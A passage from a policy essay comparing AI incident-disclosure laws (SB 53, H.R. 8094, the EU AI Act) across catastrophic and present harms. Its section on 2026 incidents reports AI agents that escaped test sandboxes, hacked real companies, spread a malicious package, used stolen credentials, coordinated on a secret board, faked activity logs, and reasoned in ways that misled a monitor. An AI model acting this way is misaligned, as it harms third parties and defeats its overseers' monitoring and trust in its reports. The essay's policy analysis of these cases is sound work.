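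Unless someone discloses the incident sooner, the public will first hear of it in the office's next annual summary, due on 1 January 2028, almost ten months after the discovery. The summary combines incidents and omits companies' names, trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. It is officially addressed to the Legislature and the governor, but the State of California's online list of agency reports has an entry for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a space for a link to each edition. The first edition is due on 1 January 2027.

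The hospitals whose passwords the model collected may never hear about it, because SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the people or organisations that an incident affects. Other laws on data breaches might require this. A hospital that notices a problem can report it through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* opens to the public as well as developers. But Cal OES only has to review the reports that developers send.

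The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep Larkfield's report confidential in March 2027, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason may be weak by 2029, when the company has withdrawn the model and the hospitals have changed their passwords.

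### Risks from internal use

SB 53 has even stricter confidentiality rules for reports on models that a company uses in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only office staff with a specific need to know may read the summary.

The law provides for an annual summary of incident reports and expressly allows officials to share the reports with legislators, but it has no such provisions for assessments of internal use. The public can read the general procedures in Larkfield's safety framework but not what the company found when it followed them. If Larkfield later releases the model, its transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. The public may never learn what it found if the company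 keeps the model for its own use.

Companies helped bring this about, because legislators made these assessments confidential in late amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. The same amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

An announcement in August 2026 showed why the public might want to know about unreleased models. OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026). The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI chose to announce this, although a confidential summary would apparently have been enough under SB 53 at that stage.

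### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and seem to have looked for the answers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described how the models found an unknown flaw in the connection between the test environment and the internet, obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems. The attack lasted several days before Hugging Face detected it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

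Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the tests.

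- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Claude used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
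- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI found.

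| Kind of incident | Claude models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | Damage far below this scale | Damage apparently far below this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No known injury | No known injury |
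| Deception of the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, since Anthropic found no concealment | Arguable, since agents faked their logs |

Only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied to Claude. The fact that the models were taking tests would not by itself have exempted Anthropic, because the tests were designed to provoke hacking, not deception of Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote in a September assessment that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The same assessment contains slight evidence to the contrary. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less sure than it claimed. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the record of the incident, the model's reasoning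 led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, and misleads a monitor as a result, is worrying, but this is far from what most people would call a deceptive technique against the developer. The state would also have had to show that the behavior increased catastrophic risk. If a model involved was trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, the law would only have encouraged a report in any case.

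OpenAI's case is closer. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique, and the test was not designed to provoke it. It is less clear whether the agents faked them in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the attack might meet parts of this definition but doubted that it met all of them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion.

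LawAI called SB 53's thresholds exceptionally high for such a light reporting duty, and noted that governments would surely want this information before mass harm occurs. This criticism is convincing, because sending four short answers to an office that will keep them secret takes a company little effort, so the usual reasons for a high threshold hardly apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, thought Newsom should have accepted his original bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is gentler but also concludes that California needs to make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

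In August, OpenAI asked for a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That definition would probably have covered the three Claude incidents that Anthropic described in July. The duty to monitor might be just as useful as the wider definition. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic took months to discover two incidents, finding one from April in July and one from January in August.

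### What the public accounts achieved

The best evidence from that summer for public disclosure is that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review two days later, found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had managed to reach by the end of the month had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had reported only to California, in confidence, Anthropic might not have known to look.

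A government office could in principle have passed on the warning, but SB 53 does not include other developers among the bodies to which officials may send incident reports. The law also does not require the office to alert companies that might have the same problem.

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, six days after identifying the incidents and within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. The account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic revised this explanation in September, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about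 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Because the first account was public, readers could see how much Anthropic had changed its mind. Under SB 53, a developer may amend an incident report when it learns more, but it does not have to. Outsiders would not see either the original report or the amended one.

These disclosures do not show that companies will always be this open. Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its systems, so OpenAI might have struggled to keep it secret. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour, since the victims had noticed nothing, but nobody can know how many companies found something similar and did not announce it.

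Governments can also test models themselves and discover incidents that an office limited to receiving reports could not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

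### Which advocates prefer which

Advocates focused on present harms more often want publication. "Stochastic Parrots" called for transparency from the companies, and creators need public summaries of training data so they can look for their own work. Yet TechEquity supported AB 2930, which originally required developers to send impact assessments to a state agency. An agency that can investigate may be more useful than a published document to someone who lost a job because of a biased program.

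Safety-focused advocates have more reason to accept confidentiality because they want details about weapons and hacking that nobody should publish. The Future of Life Institute compares companies partly on their incident reports to governments. But Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 when it would still have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, so they evidently did not think the whole subject was too dangerous to make public.

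Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is closer to the safety-focused side, has supported both approaches. It endorsed H.R. 8094, the federal bill that would make developers publish information about their models. In October 2026 it proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in model development, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

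The two positions are compatible. A model's intended uses and known faults matter to everyone who uses it. How far a company has automated its own research matters most to officials who worry that AI may start to improve faster than they can respond, and rivals would be eager to know the details. The kind of information therefore seems to predict an organisation's preference better than its camp does.

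Demands for public disclosure also cross party lines. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to release its voluntary AI security framework. This dispute was about the government's own document rather than a company's report. The case for secrecy is weaker here because companies can choose whether to follow the framework, and outsiders can't criticise a company for ignoring commitments they haven't read. If the framework contained sensitive security details, the White House could have removed them and published the rest.

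### Between publication and secrecy

Legislators have options between full public disclosure and confidential reporting to government. They can let companies redact documents, give different readers different amounts of detail, or have a government body publish information without naming its source.

SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents if they give reasons, so readers can see that something is missing and judge whether the reasons are credible. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed something similar for safety cases, in which a company explains why its model won't cause a catastrophe. The same approach could work for incident reports. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident within a week of its July account, and withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations. But redaction works badly when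 officials have no clear right to check the redacted text, as under SB 53.

Kolt and colleagues developed the most detailed proposal for tiered access. Governments would see everything, including the training methods and computing power behind current and future models. Other developers and independent experts would see only information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to receive anyone else's. If Larkfield's model attacked a hospital, rival companies would learn how the attack worked but not how Larkfield had trained the model.

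This would have allowed a warning like OpenAI's to reach Anthropic without a public announcement. It also depends on a government office that is secure, technically competent, independent and powerful enough to act, and Kolt and colleagues admit that governments still have to build these abilities. The general public is not among the recipients, so an injured patient would learn nothing unless an expert or official decided to speak.

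Harms-focused advocates would probably object most to the safe harbours that Kolt and colleagues suggest, which would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. Victims would lose little if the protection covered only the act of reporting, but if it also stopped them from using a report as evidence, companies would report more candidly while victims would find it harder to prove their claims. SB 53 has no such safe harbour. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a court might still order a company to produce one in a lawsuit.

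METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what tiered access can add to public disclosure. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR tentatively agreed, largely because the models were not yet capable enough. But METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, so someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in it.

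The review supports both sides of the argument. METR could reach a better judgement because it saw confidential material, and it was free to publish its conclusion for everyone else's benefit. An official who read the same examples under SB 53's rules on internal use would have had no similar way to correct the public impression. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate the break-ins, including transcripts and employees who may share confidential information, under an initial eight-week agreement. But Anthropic could choose whom to let in, and a less confident company could decline to let anyone in.

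Anonymous publication through a government body is the least burdensome of these designs for companies. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that when a laboratory first observes a major new capability, the federal AI Safety Institute could announce this without naming the laboratory or explaining how it achieved the result. That may be enough for a safety-focused advocate, who mainly needs to know that such a model exists. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its own supplier had the incident, or to a patient who wants to sue.

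Anonymity may not last long either, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and, as Kolt and colleagues note, readers may be able to identify a developer from its tests. If California's annual summary describes an incident in any detail, journalists will probably guess whose it was. The office can prevent this by writing vaguely, but then researchers will learn little. The first summary may contain little anyway, since the best-known incidents of 2026 did not qualify.

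Legislators could also require companies to publish the basic facts of an incident and report the details in confidence. Larkfield would publish a short notice within 15 days, giving its name, the date, the harm and the kinds of organisation affected, and would send the technical account to the state confidentially. Once hospitals had repaired the flaw, the state could release that account with any genuine trade secrets removed. SB 53 doesn't require the public notice or the later release.

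## Whether one disclosure law can serve both present-harm and catastrophic-risk goals

Legislators have to decide which dangers a developer's reports should cover, as well as who should read them. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so advocates who worry about children or discrimination need other laws. The European Union has tried to cover both kinds of risk in one statute, as have the sponsors of H.R. 8094 in Congress and of bills in Illinois, Utah and Nebraska.

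### The case for one law

Both groups need to know what developers have tested and what they found. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A child-safety group could ask for the same disclosures about risks to children.

Sometimes a single test result matters to both groups. Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, finds that its model's safeguards weaken after a hundred messages. The chatbot might then encourage a teenager who talks to it every night to hurt himself, or give a patient extremist instructions for growing a pathogen. If one law covers both risks, Larkfield has to explain the fault once, and neither group has to rely on the other to notice it.

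The two groups also rely on the same reporting channels and whistleblowers. An engineer who sees managers cut a month of testing to a week may not know whether the model will first harm a child or a hospital. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, made a similar point when he presented HB 286 to a legislative committee in January 2026. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia described the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had been using ChatGPT, and blamed a company that had rushed out a model to keep up with a competitor. Safety-focused advocates fear the same commercial pressure.

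Fiefia's bill shows what a combined law might look like. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large frontier developers to publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. Those with a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors would also have needed a "child protection plan". Developers would have had to report both catastrophic-risk and child safety incidents to the same state office within 15 days, and a single case of severe emotional distress could have counted as a child safety incident. The bill's whistleblower rules covered employees in general, unlike SB 53's special protections.

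Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) records the parent-teacher association's support for HB 286, which died in March 2026. A Nebraska bill also defined both catastrophic risks and child safety incidents.

The last step in the argument is that a regulator built for one kind of risk can learn to handle the other. States struggle to find people who can tell a good test of a model from a bad one, but once hired, those people can read reports on either kind of risk. California has begun to hire such people, including Michael Chen, who helped Ziosi and others write *Trust but Verify* and now works at the Office of Emergency Services. HB 286 would have let Utah spend fines on technical experts and investigators for both parts of the law.

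This step is weaker than the others because an emergency services office knows much more about cyberattacks than about depressed teenagers, although specialists in testing can judge whether Larkfield ran enough trials. H.R. 8094 tries to avoid this problem by having the FTC consult a federal standards institute and advocates for consumers and civil rights.

### Where the two purposes diverge

A test for help with biological weapons examines a model, but whether hiring is unfair also depends on the instructions an employer gives the model and what the employer does with its answers. Suppose a fair model would give two groups of applicants the same scores, spread evenly between 50 and 100, but Larkfield's model takes three points off anyone with a foreign-sounding name.

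One employer interviews applicants who score at least 90, which includes 20% of the first group and 14% of the second. Another interviews everyone who scores at least 60, which includes 80% of the first group and 74% of the second. American regulators' rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The first employer fails because 14 is 70% of 20, and the second passes because 74 is 92.5% of 80. Larkfield can disclose the three-point gap, but it does not know either employer's cut-off.

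H.R. 8094, a U.S. House bill, would require a company that builds on another developer's model to link to that developer's disclosures and describe its own significant changes. But this would apply only if the company meets one of the bill's tests, such as having 10 million monthly users, and many makers of hiring software would not meet any of them.

The two purposes also call for different ways of choosing which companies to cover. Computing power is a reasonable first sign of a dangerous capability, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it, alongside other measures, to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but it is becoming less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that initial training once accounted for 90–99% of total computing power and predicted a model's abilities fairly well. Developers now rely heavily on other techniques,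 such as training a model on the output of a stronger one, and the usual ways of counting computing power often leave these out.

When assessing a chatbot's risk to teenagers, its number of users matters more than its computing power. A companion chatbot that runs on a small model can reach millions of children. HB 286 would not have covered such a chatbot, because even the bill's child protection rules applied only to developers that had crossed the 10^26 computing threshold and had at least $500 million in revenue. The Illinois bill that addressed catastrophic and child safety risks together handled this better by setting a separate, much lower revenue threshold for chatbots.

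Legislators also have to list the risks the law covers, and companies will resist each addition. Deciding who can read the disclosures is easier, even though job applicants need public information about hiring and most details about pathogens should stay secret. H.R. 8094 would let the FTC decide which information to publish and which to keep confidential.

A single statute could still serve both goals, but it would probably need separate definitions, thresholds and intended readers for each.

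### The European Union's combined law

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the fullest attempt at a combined law. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date and show it to regulators on request. They must also tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish the summary of training content that creators wanted. Only the summary has to be public. Open-source developers are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform companies unless their models pose a "systemic risk", although CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the requirement to keep documentation up to date as applying to all developers of general-purpose models.

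Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks, run state-of-the-art tests, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its reach, for example if many businesses use it.

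The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to fulfil them. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) compare the Code to an instruction manual in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* and report that the drafting had close to 1,000 participants. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that follow it can presume that they comply with the Act.

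The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that most of the draft's commitments applied only to this last group of developers. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

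The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, including recruitment, so European legislators didn't expect the rules on models to deal with unfair hiring on their own. How much the rules on models should contribute became the main dispute over the Code. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

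### The dispute over systemic risks

The third draft of the Code, published on 11 March 2025, required developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, threats to democracy and harm to the environment. Safety-focused advocates kept their main concerns on the compulsory list, while harms-focused advocates lost most of theirs.

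Eight people who negotiated the AI Act, most of them current or former members of the European Parliament, protested to the Commission two weeks later. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Brando Benifei, Carme Artigas, Axel Voss and their colleagues called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow a law that legislators had agreed on. They came from parties of the left, centre and right. Sixteen organisations and individuals then made similar objections in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the European Writers' Council, and two think tanks that also work on the dangers of advanced AI, Pour Demain and The Future Society. Some safety-focused advocates therefore supported a longer list even though their own priorities were already on it.

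The dispute was partly about the wording of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The drafters seem to have reasoned that small and old models also discriminate, so discrimination is not specific to the most advanced ones. In their reply, the legislators left out the words about capabilities and quoted a later part of the same definition, which mentions harm to fundamental rights, and one of the Act's introductory passages, which mentions discrimination.

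Their better argument was that the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because very many people use it, so it would be odd to make the developer assess only dangers that come from exceptional ability. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that cost relatively little to train. The Commission could classify R1 this way because of its popularity, but under the third draft DeepSeek would not have had to assess whether the model discriminated.

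Some supporters of the draft argued that companies that build products are better placed to deal with threats to fundamental rights. The example of the two employers shows why this is partly true. But the three-point penalty comes from Larkfield's model, and a small company that makes recruitment software might struggle to find the cause without access to the training data. The signatories of the civil society letter warned that if developers could leave discrimination out of their assessments, they could also refuse to give these companies information about it.

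Another argument was that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks included a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias. Companies wrote these frameworks to address catastrophic risk, so they are a convenient starting point for rules on that risk but a poor guide to what else a law should cover.

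CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treats privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks. Yoshua Bengio, who edited that report, was also one of the Code's chairs. Hugging Face's comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, objected to the compulsory list of risks for different reasons. The company wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns and worried that the selected risks would exclude small companies and researchers.

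Politics probably contributed to the weaker draft too. Fortune (2025) reported that Benifei thought the political climate might be a factor. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one participant at a workshop for civil society groups defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on innovation.

The three protest documents came from overlapping circles. Laura Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years, Laura Lazaro Cabrera worked for CDT Europe, which signed the civil society letter, and David Evan Harris signed the letter himself. This doesn't make the critics' arguments worse, but it makes the documents weaker evidence of broad agreement than three independent protests would be.

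The final Code, published in July 2025, was a compromise. The same four dangers are the only ones that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess in full. But signatories must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code's examples include discrimination, privacy and public mental health. If a company concludes that one of these is systemic, it must assess and reduce it as it would the four. Considering discrimination is therefore no longer simply optional, although the company makes the first judgement about whether the risk is systemic.

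According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and another member of the Parliament, Michael McNamara, welcomed this outcome as a first level of protection but worried about how it would work in practice. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from WITNESS, a human rights group that had joined the protests in March, was more critical. It included the complaint that the private sector's interests had come before requests for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

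### Three cases under three laws

Suppose that Larkfield used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, has revenue above $500 million and runs a chatbot with 12 million monthly users. It does business in California and Europe and has signed the whole European Code. Suppose also that Congress has passed H.R. 8094 and the FTC's rules are in force. Before the model's release, Larkfield's testers make three discoveries.

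**A chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm.** The testers find that in long conversations the model sometimes tells unhappy teenagers that hurting themselves would bring relief. After the model is released, a 15-year-old follows this advice and dies.

SB 53 does not require Larkfield to publish the test result, and the death is probably not a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes a single death as such an incident, but the law does not define that phrase. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that ignores its instructions about suicide is out of control, but a court would more likely take the phrase to mean a model that escapes its developer's supervision.

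Under H.R. 8094, Larkfield would have to describe the risk and its precautions with minors when it released the model, so parents could read about the danger in advance. But for incidents, the bill requires a company to disclose only its procedures for handling them, so parents might never learn from Larkfield that a child had died.

The European rules come closer to covering the death than to covering the test result. Under the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health can be a serious incident. Larkfield would have to report the death to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, within ten days of learning that the model might have contributed. Before the release, Larkfield would have had to consider whether the danger to teenagers was systemic. It might have decided that the danger was not systemic, because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation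 concerns attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers.

Under SB 53, Larkfield can keep silent about the three-point penalty that makes its model rank job applicants unfairly. Under H.R. 8094, it would have to disclose the bias as a foreseen limitation and describe its precautions on hiring questions. That would help an employer choosing between models. It would help a rejected applicant less, because she may not know that the employer used AI or which company made it.

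The European rules on high-risk uses address her problem more directly. The company that turns Larkfield's model into recruitment software must test the software and tell employers, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Employers must tell applicants that they are using such a system. Larkfield must give the software company information about the model's limitations. If the software leads an employer to break European discrimination law, that can count as a serious incident, but Larkfield can hardly report the incident unless someone tells it what happened.

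**A model that helps with a biological weapon.** The testers find that the model can guide a person with little training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. All three laws cover this case. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its results by the release date, with redactions if necessary. H.R. 8094 would require Larkfield to describe its performance and precautions on questions about biological weapons, though the FTC could keep sensitive details secret. Under the Code, Larkfield must send the AI Office a detailed report by the time it releases the model, and publish a summary if needed to assess or reduce the risk.

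SB 53 works less well if Larkfield discovers the problem a month after release. No one has died, so there is no critical safety incident to report, and a new transparency report is due only with a new or substantially modified model. Larkfield must not mislead people about the risk, but it can apparently stay silent about it. The European Code requires signatories to update their reports when new evidence undermines their reasons for considering a model acceptable. H.R. 8094 would let the FTC require disclosures throughout a model's life.

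| Case | Law | What Larkfield or others disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | SB 53 | Probably nothing | No one | – |
| Self-harm | H.R. 8094 | The risk, and precautions with minors | The public | By release |
| Self-harm | EU AI Act | The teenager's death | AI Office and national authorities | Within 10 days |
| Hiring | SB 53 | Nothing | No one | – |
| Hiring | H.R. 8094 | The known bias, and precautions on hiring | The public | By release |
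| Hiring | EU AI Act | Limits of the model and software; the fact that an employer uses AI | Software company and employers; applicants | When the rules on high-risk uses apply |
| Biological weapon | SB 53 | Summary of the assessment and results | The public | By release |
| Biological weapon | H.R. 8094 | Performance and precautions; sensitive details | The public; the FTC alone | By release |
| Biological weapon | EU AI Act | Detailed assessment; a summary if necessary | AI Office; the public | By release |

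H.R. 8094 looks best in the table for people who want public information about all three dangers, partly because the FTC has not yet written the detailed rules and could make them vague. The European Union also covers all three cases, but it needs separate rules for models and uses, and much of the information goes to regulators. SB 53 covers one of the three cases, as its drafters intended.

### Whether catastrophic risk draws attention from present harm

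Many harms-focused advocates worry that a law like SB 53 will use up legislators' time and goodwill while people continue to suffer from ordinary AI systems. In comments posted by the AI Now Institute, apparently about SB 1047, Sarah Myers West applauded the effort to prevent harm before a product reaches the market, but noted that the measure did nothing about biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare. Local News Matters reported a similar complaint about the many AI bills that California's legislators sent to Newsom, apparently in 2024. Critics thought the bills failed to stop some of the most worrying harms, such as discrimination by businesses and government.

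In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together* (2025), Drew Liebert and David Evan Harris, who work on technology policy at California Common Cause, called SB 53 an initial but important effort. But they regretted that legislators had shelved a proposal to make companies assess and disclose how automated systems affect decisions about housing, jobs and credit. They added that none of the laws from the 2025 session matched the breadth of the EU's AI Act.

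Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said that it covers only some of the risks of AI. When Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed ordinary Californians' views of AI in an October 2025 interview in *Scaling Laws*, Wiener distinguished "the catastrophic risk that our legislation dealt with" from algorithmic discrimination, rapid job loss, and chatbots that try to persuade a child to commit suicide. He took these other worries seriously and mentioned several colleagues who worked on AI and child protection. He also complained that some supporters of SB 1047 had imagined a bigger bill than he had written. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise described SB 53 as dealing with "a particular subset of the risks" in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

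Wiener's position is reasonable if other bills cover the rest, and SB 53 leaves room for them. The law prevents cities and counties from making rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not restrict local rules on discrimination or child safety.

Legislators did pass a separate bill for children, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It requires companies with companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who talk about suicide. From July 2027, they must also file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include how often they referred users to crisis services. If Larkfield's chatbot qualifies as a companion, SB 243 would require the company to disclose some of what SB 53 lets it leave out.

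The reply is less convincing for job applicants, because the bill that would have helped them did not pass. But it is hard to blame SB 53 for this, since legislators might have shelved the bill even if nobody had worried about catastrophes. Liebert and Harris describe fierce opposition from parts of the technology industry, and requiring disclosure from every company that uses AI to choose tenants or employees would have affected far more businesses than a law on a few frontier developers.

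A combined law would not necessarily have served the applicants better. The clearest case of catastrophic risks displacing discrimination comes from the European Code, whose drafters considered both for the same list. To reduce the burden on companies, they kept weapons and loss of control and made discrimination optional. In California, anyone who wanted to weaken the hiring proposal had to do so in a separate bill, where the proposal's supporters could at least see what they had lost.

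## What disclosure laws have changed in practice

A disclosure law can cover every danger that either group worries about and still change nothing, because publishing a fact does not make anyone act on it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure laws on many subjects and described the successful ones as working through an "action cycle". Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, publishes the finding that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. Parents read and understand the finding, and some move their children to another chatbot. Larkfield notices that it is losing customers and fixes the fault. If any of these steps fails, the law changes little beyond getting the finding published.

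*Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham's essay on AI, describes how each step can fail. Companies may publish information that people cannot find, use or understand. Customers may have no real alternative, or no time to look for one. Even if they switch, the company may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk. Inability is a particular problem for AI, since developers do not always know how to correct a model's behaviour.

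The cycle works much better for some dangers than for others. Parents can sometimes choose a different chatbot, but a job applicant cannot choose the software an employer uses to rank her. Customers have even less influence over catastrophic risk. If Larkfield's model helps someone make a virus, most of the victims will never have used it, and its satisfied customers will have had little reason to switch. For that kind of risk, officials, journalists, employees or investors have to respond to the disclosure.

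### Restaurants and company accounts

Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display the letter grade from their hygiene inspection since 1998. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose afterwards and that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their cleanliness. Every step of the cycle seems to have worked. Diners saw the grade at the door, just before deciding where to eat, and owners with a C could see that they were losing customers.

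Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%, but that result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness later fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their rules. The evidence that restaurants changed their conduct is therefore stronger than the evidence of any benefit to diners' health.

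SB 53 lacks two features that helped the restaurant grades work. Public inspectors graded every restaurant by the same standards, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety framework and reports on its own tests. Diners could also read a grade in a second, while a system card can run to more than a hundred pages.

Financial reporting is a closer comparison, because its main readers are professionals. Graham notes that the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first produce standardised reports or cover railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called them a "modest first installment". Investors then pressed for more, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the reports, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. A weak disclosure law can therefore grow stronger, though Graham does not measure how much these laws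 changed companies' behaviour. Strengthening them also took decades, which is a long time to wait for an adequate law on frontier AI.

### What developers published under SB 53

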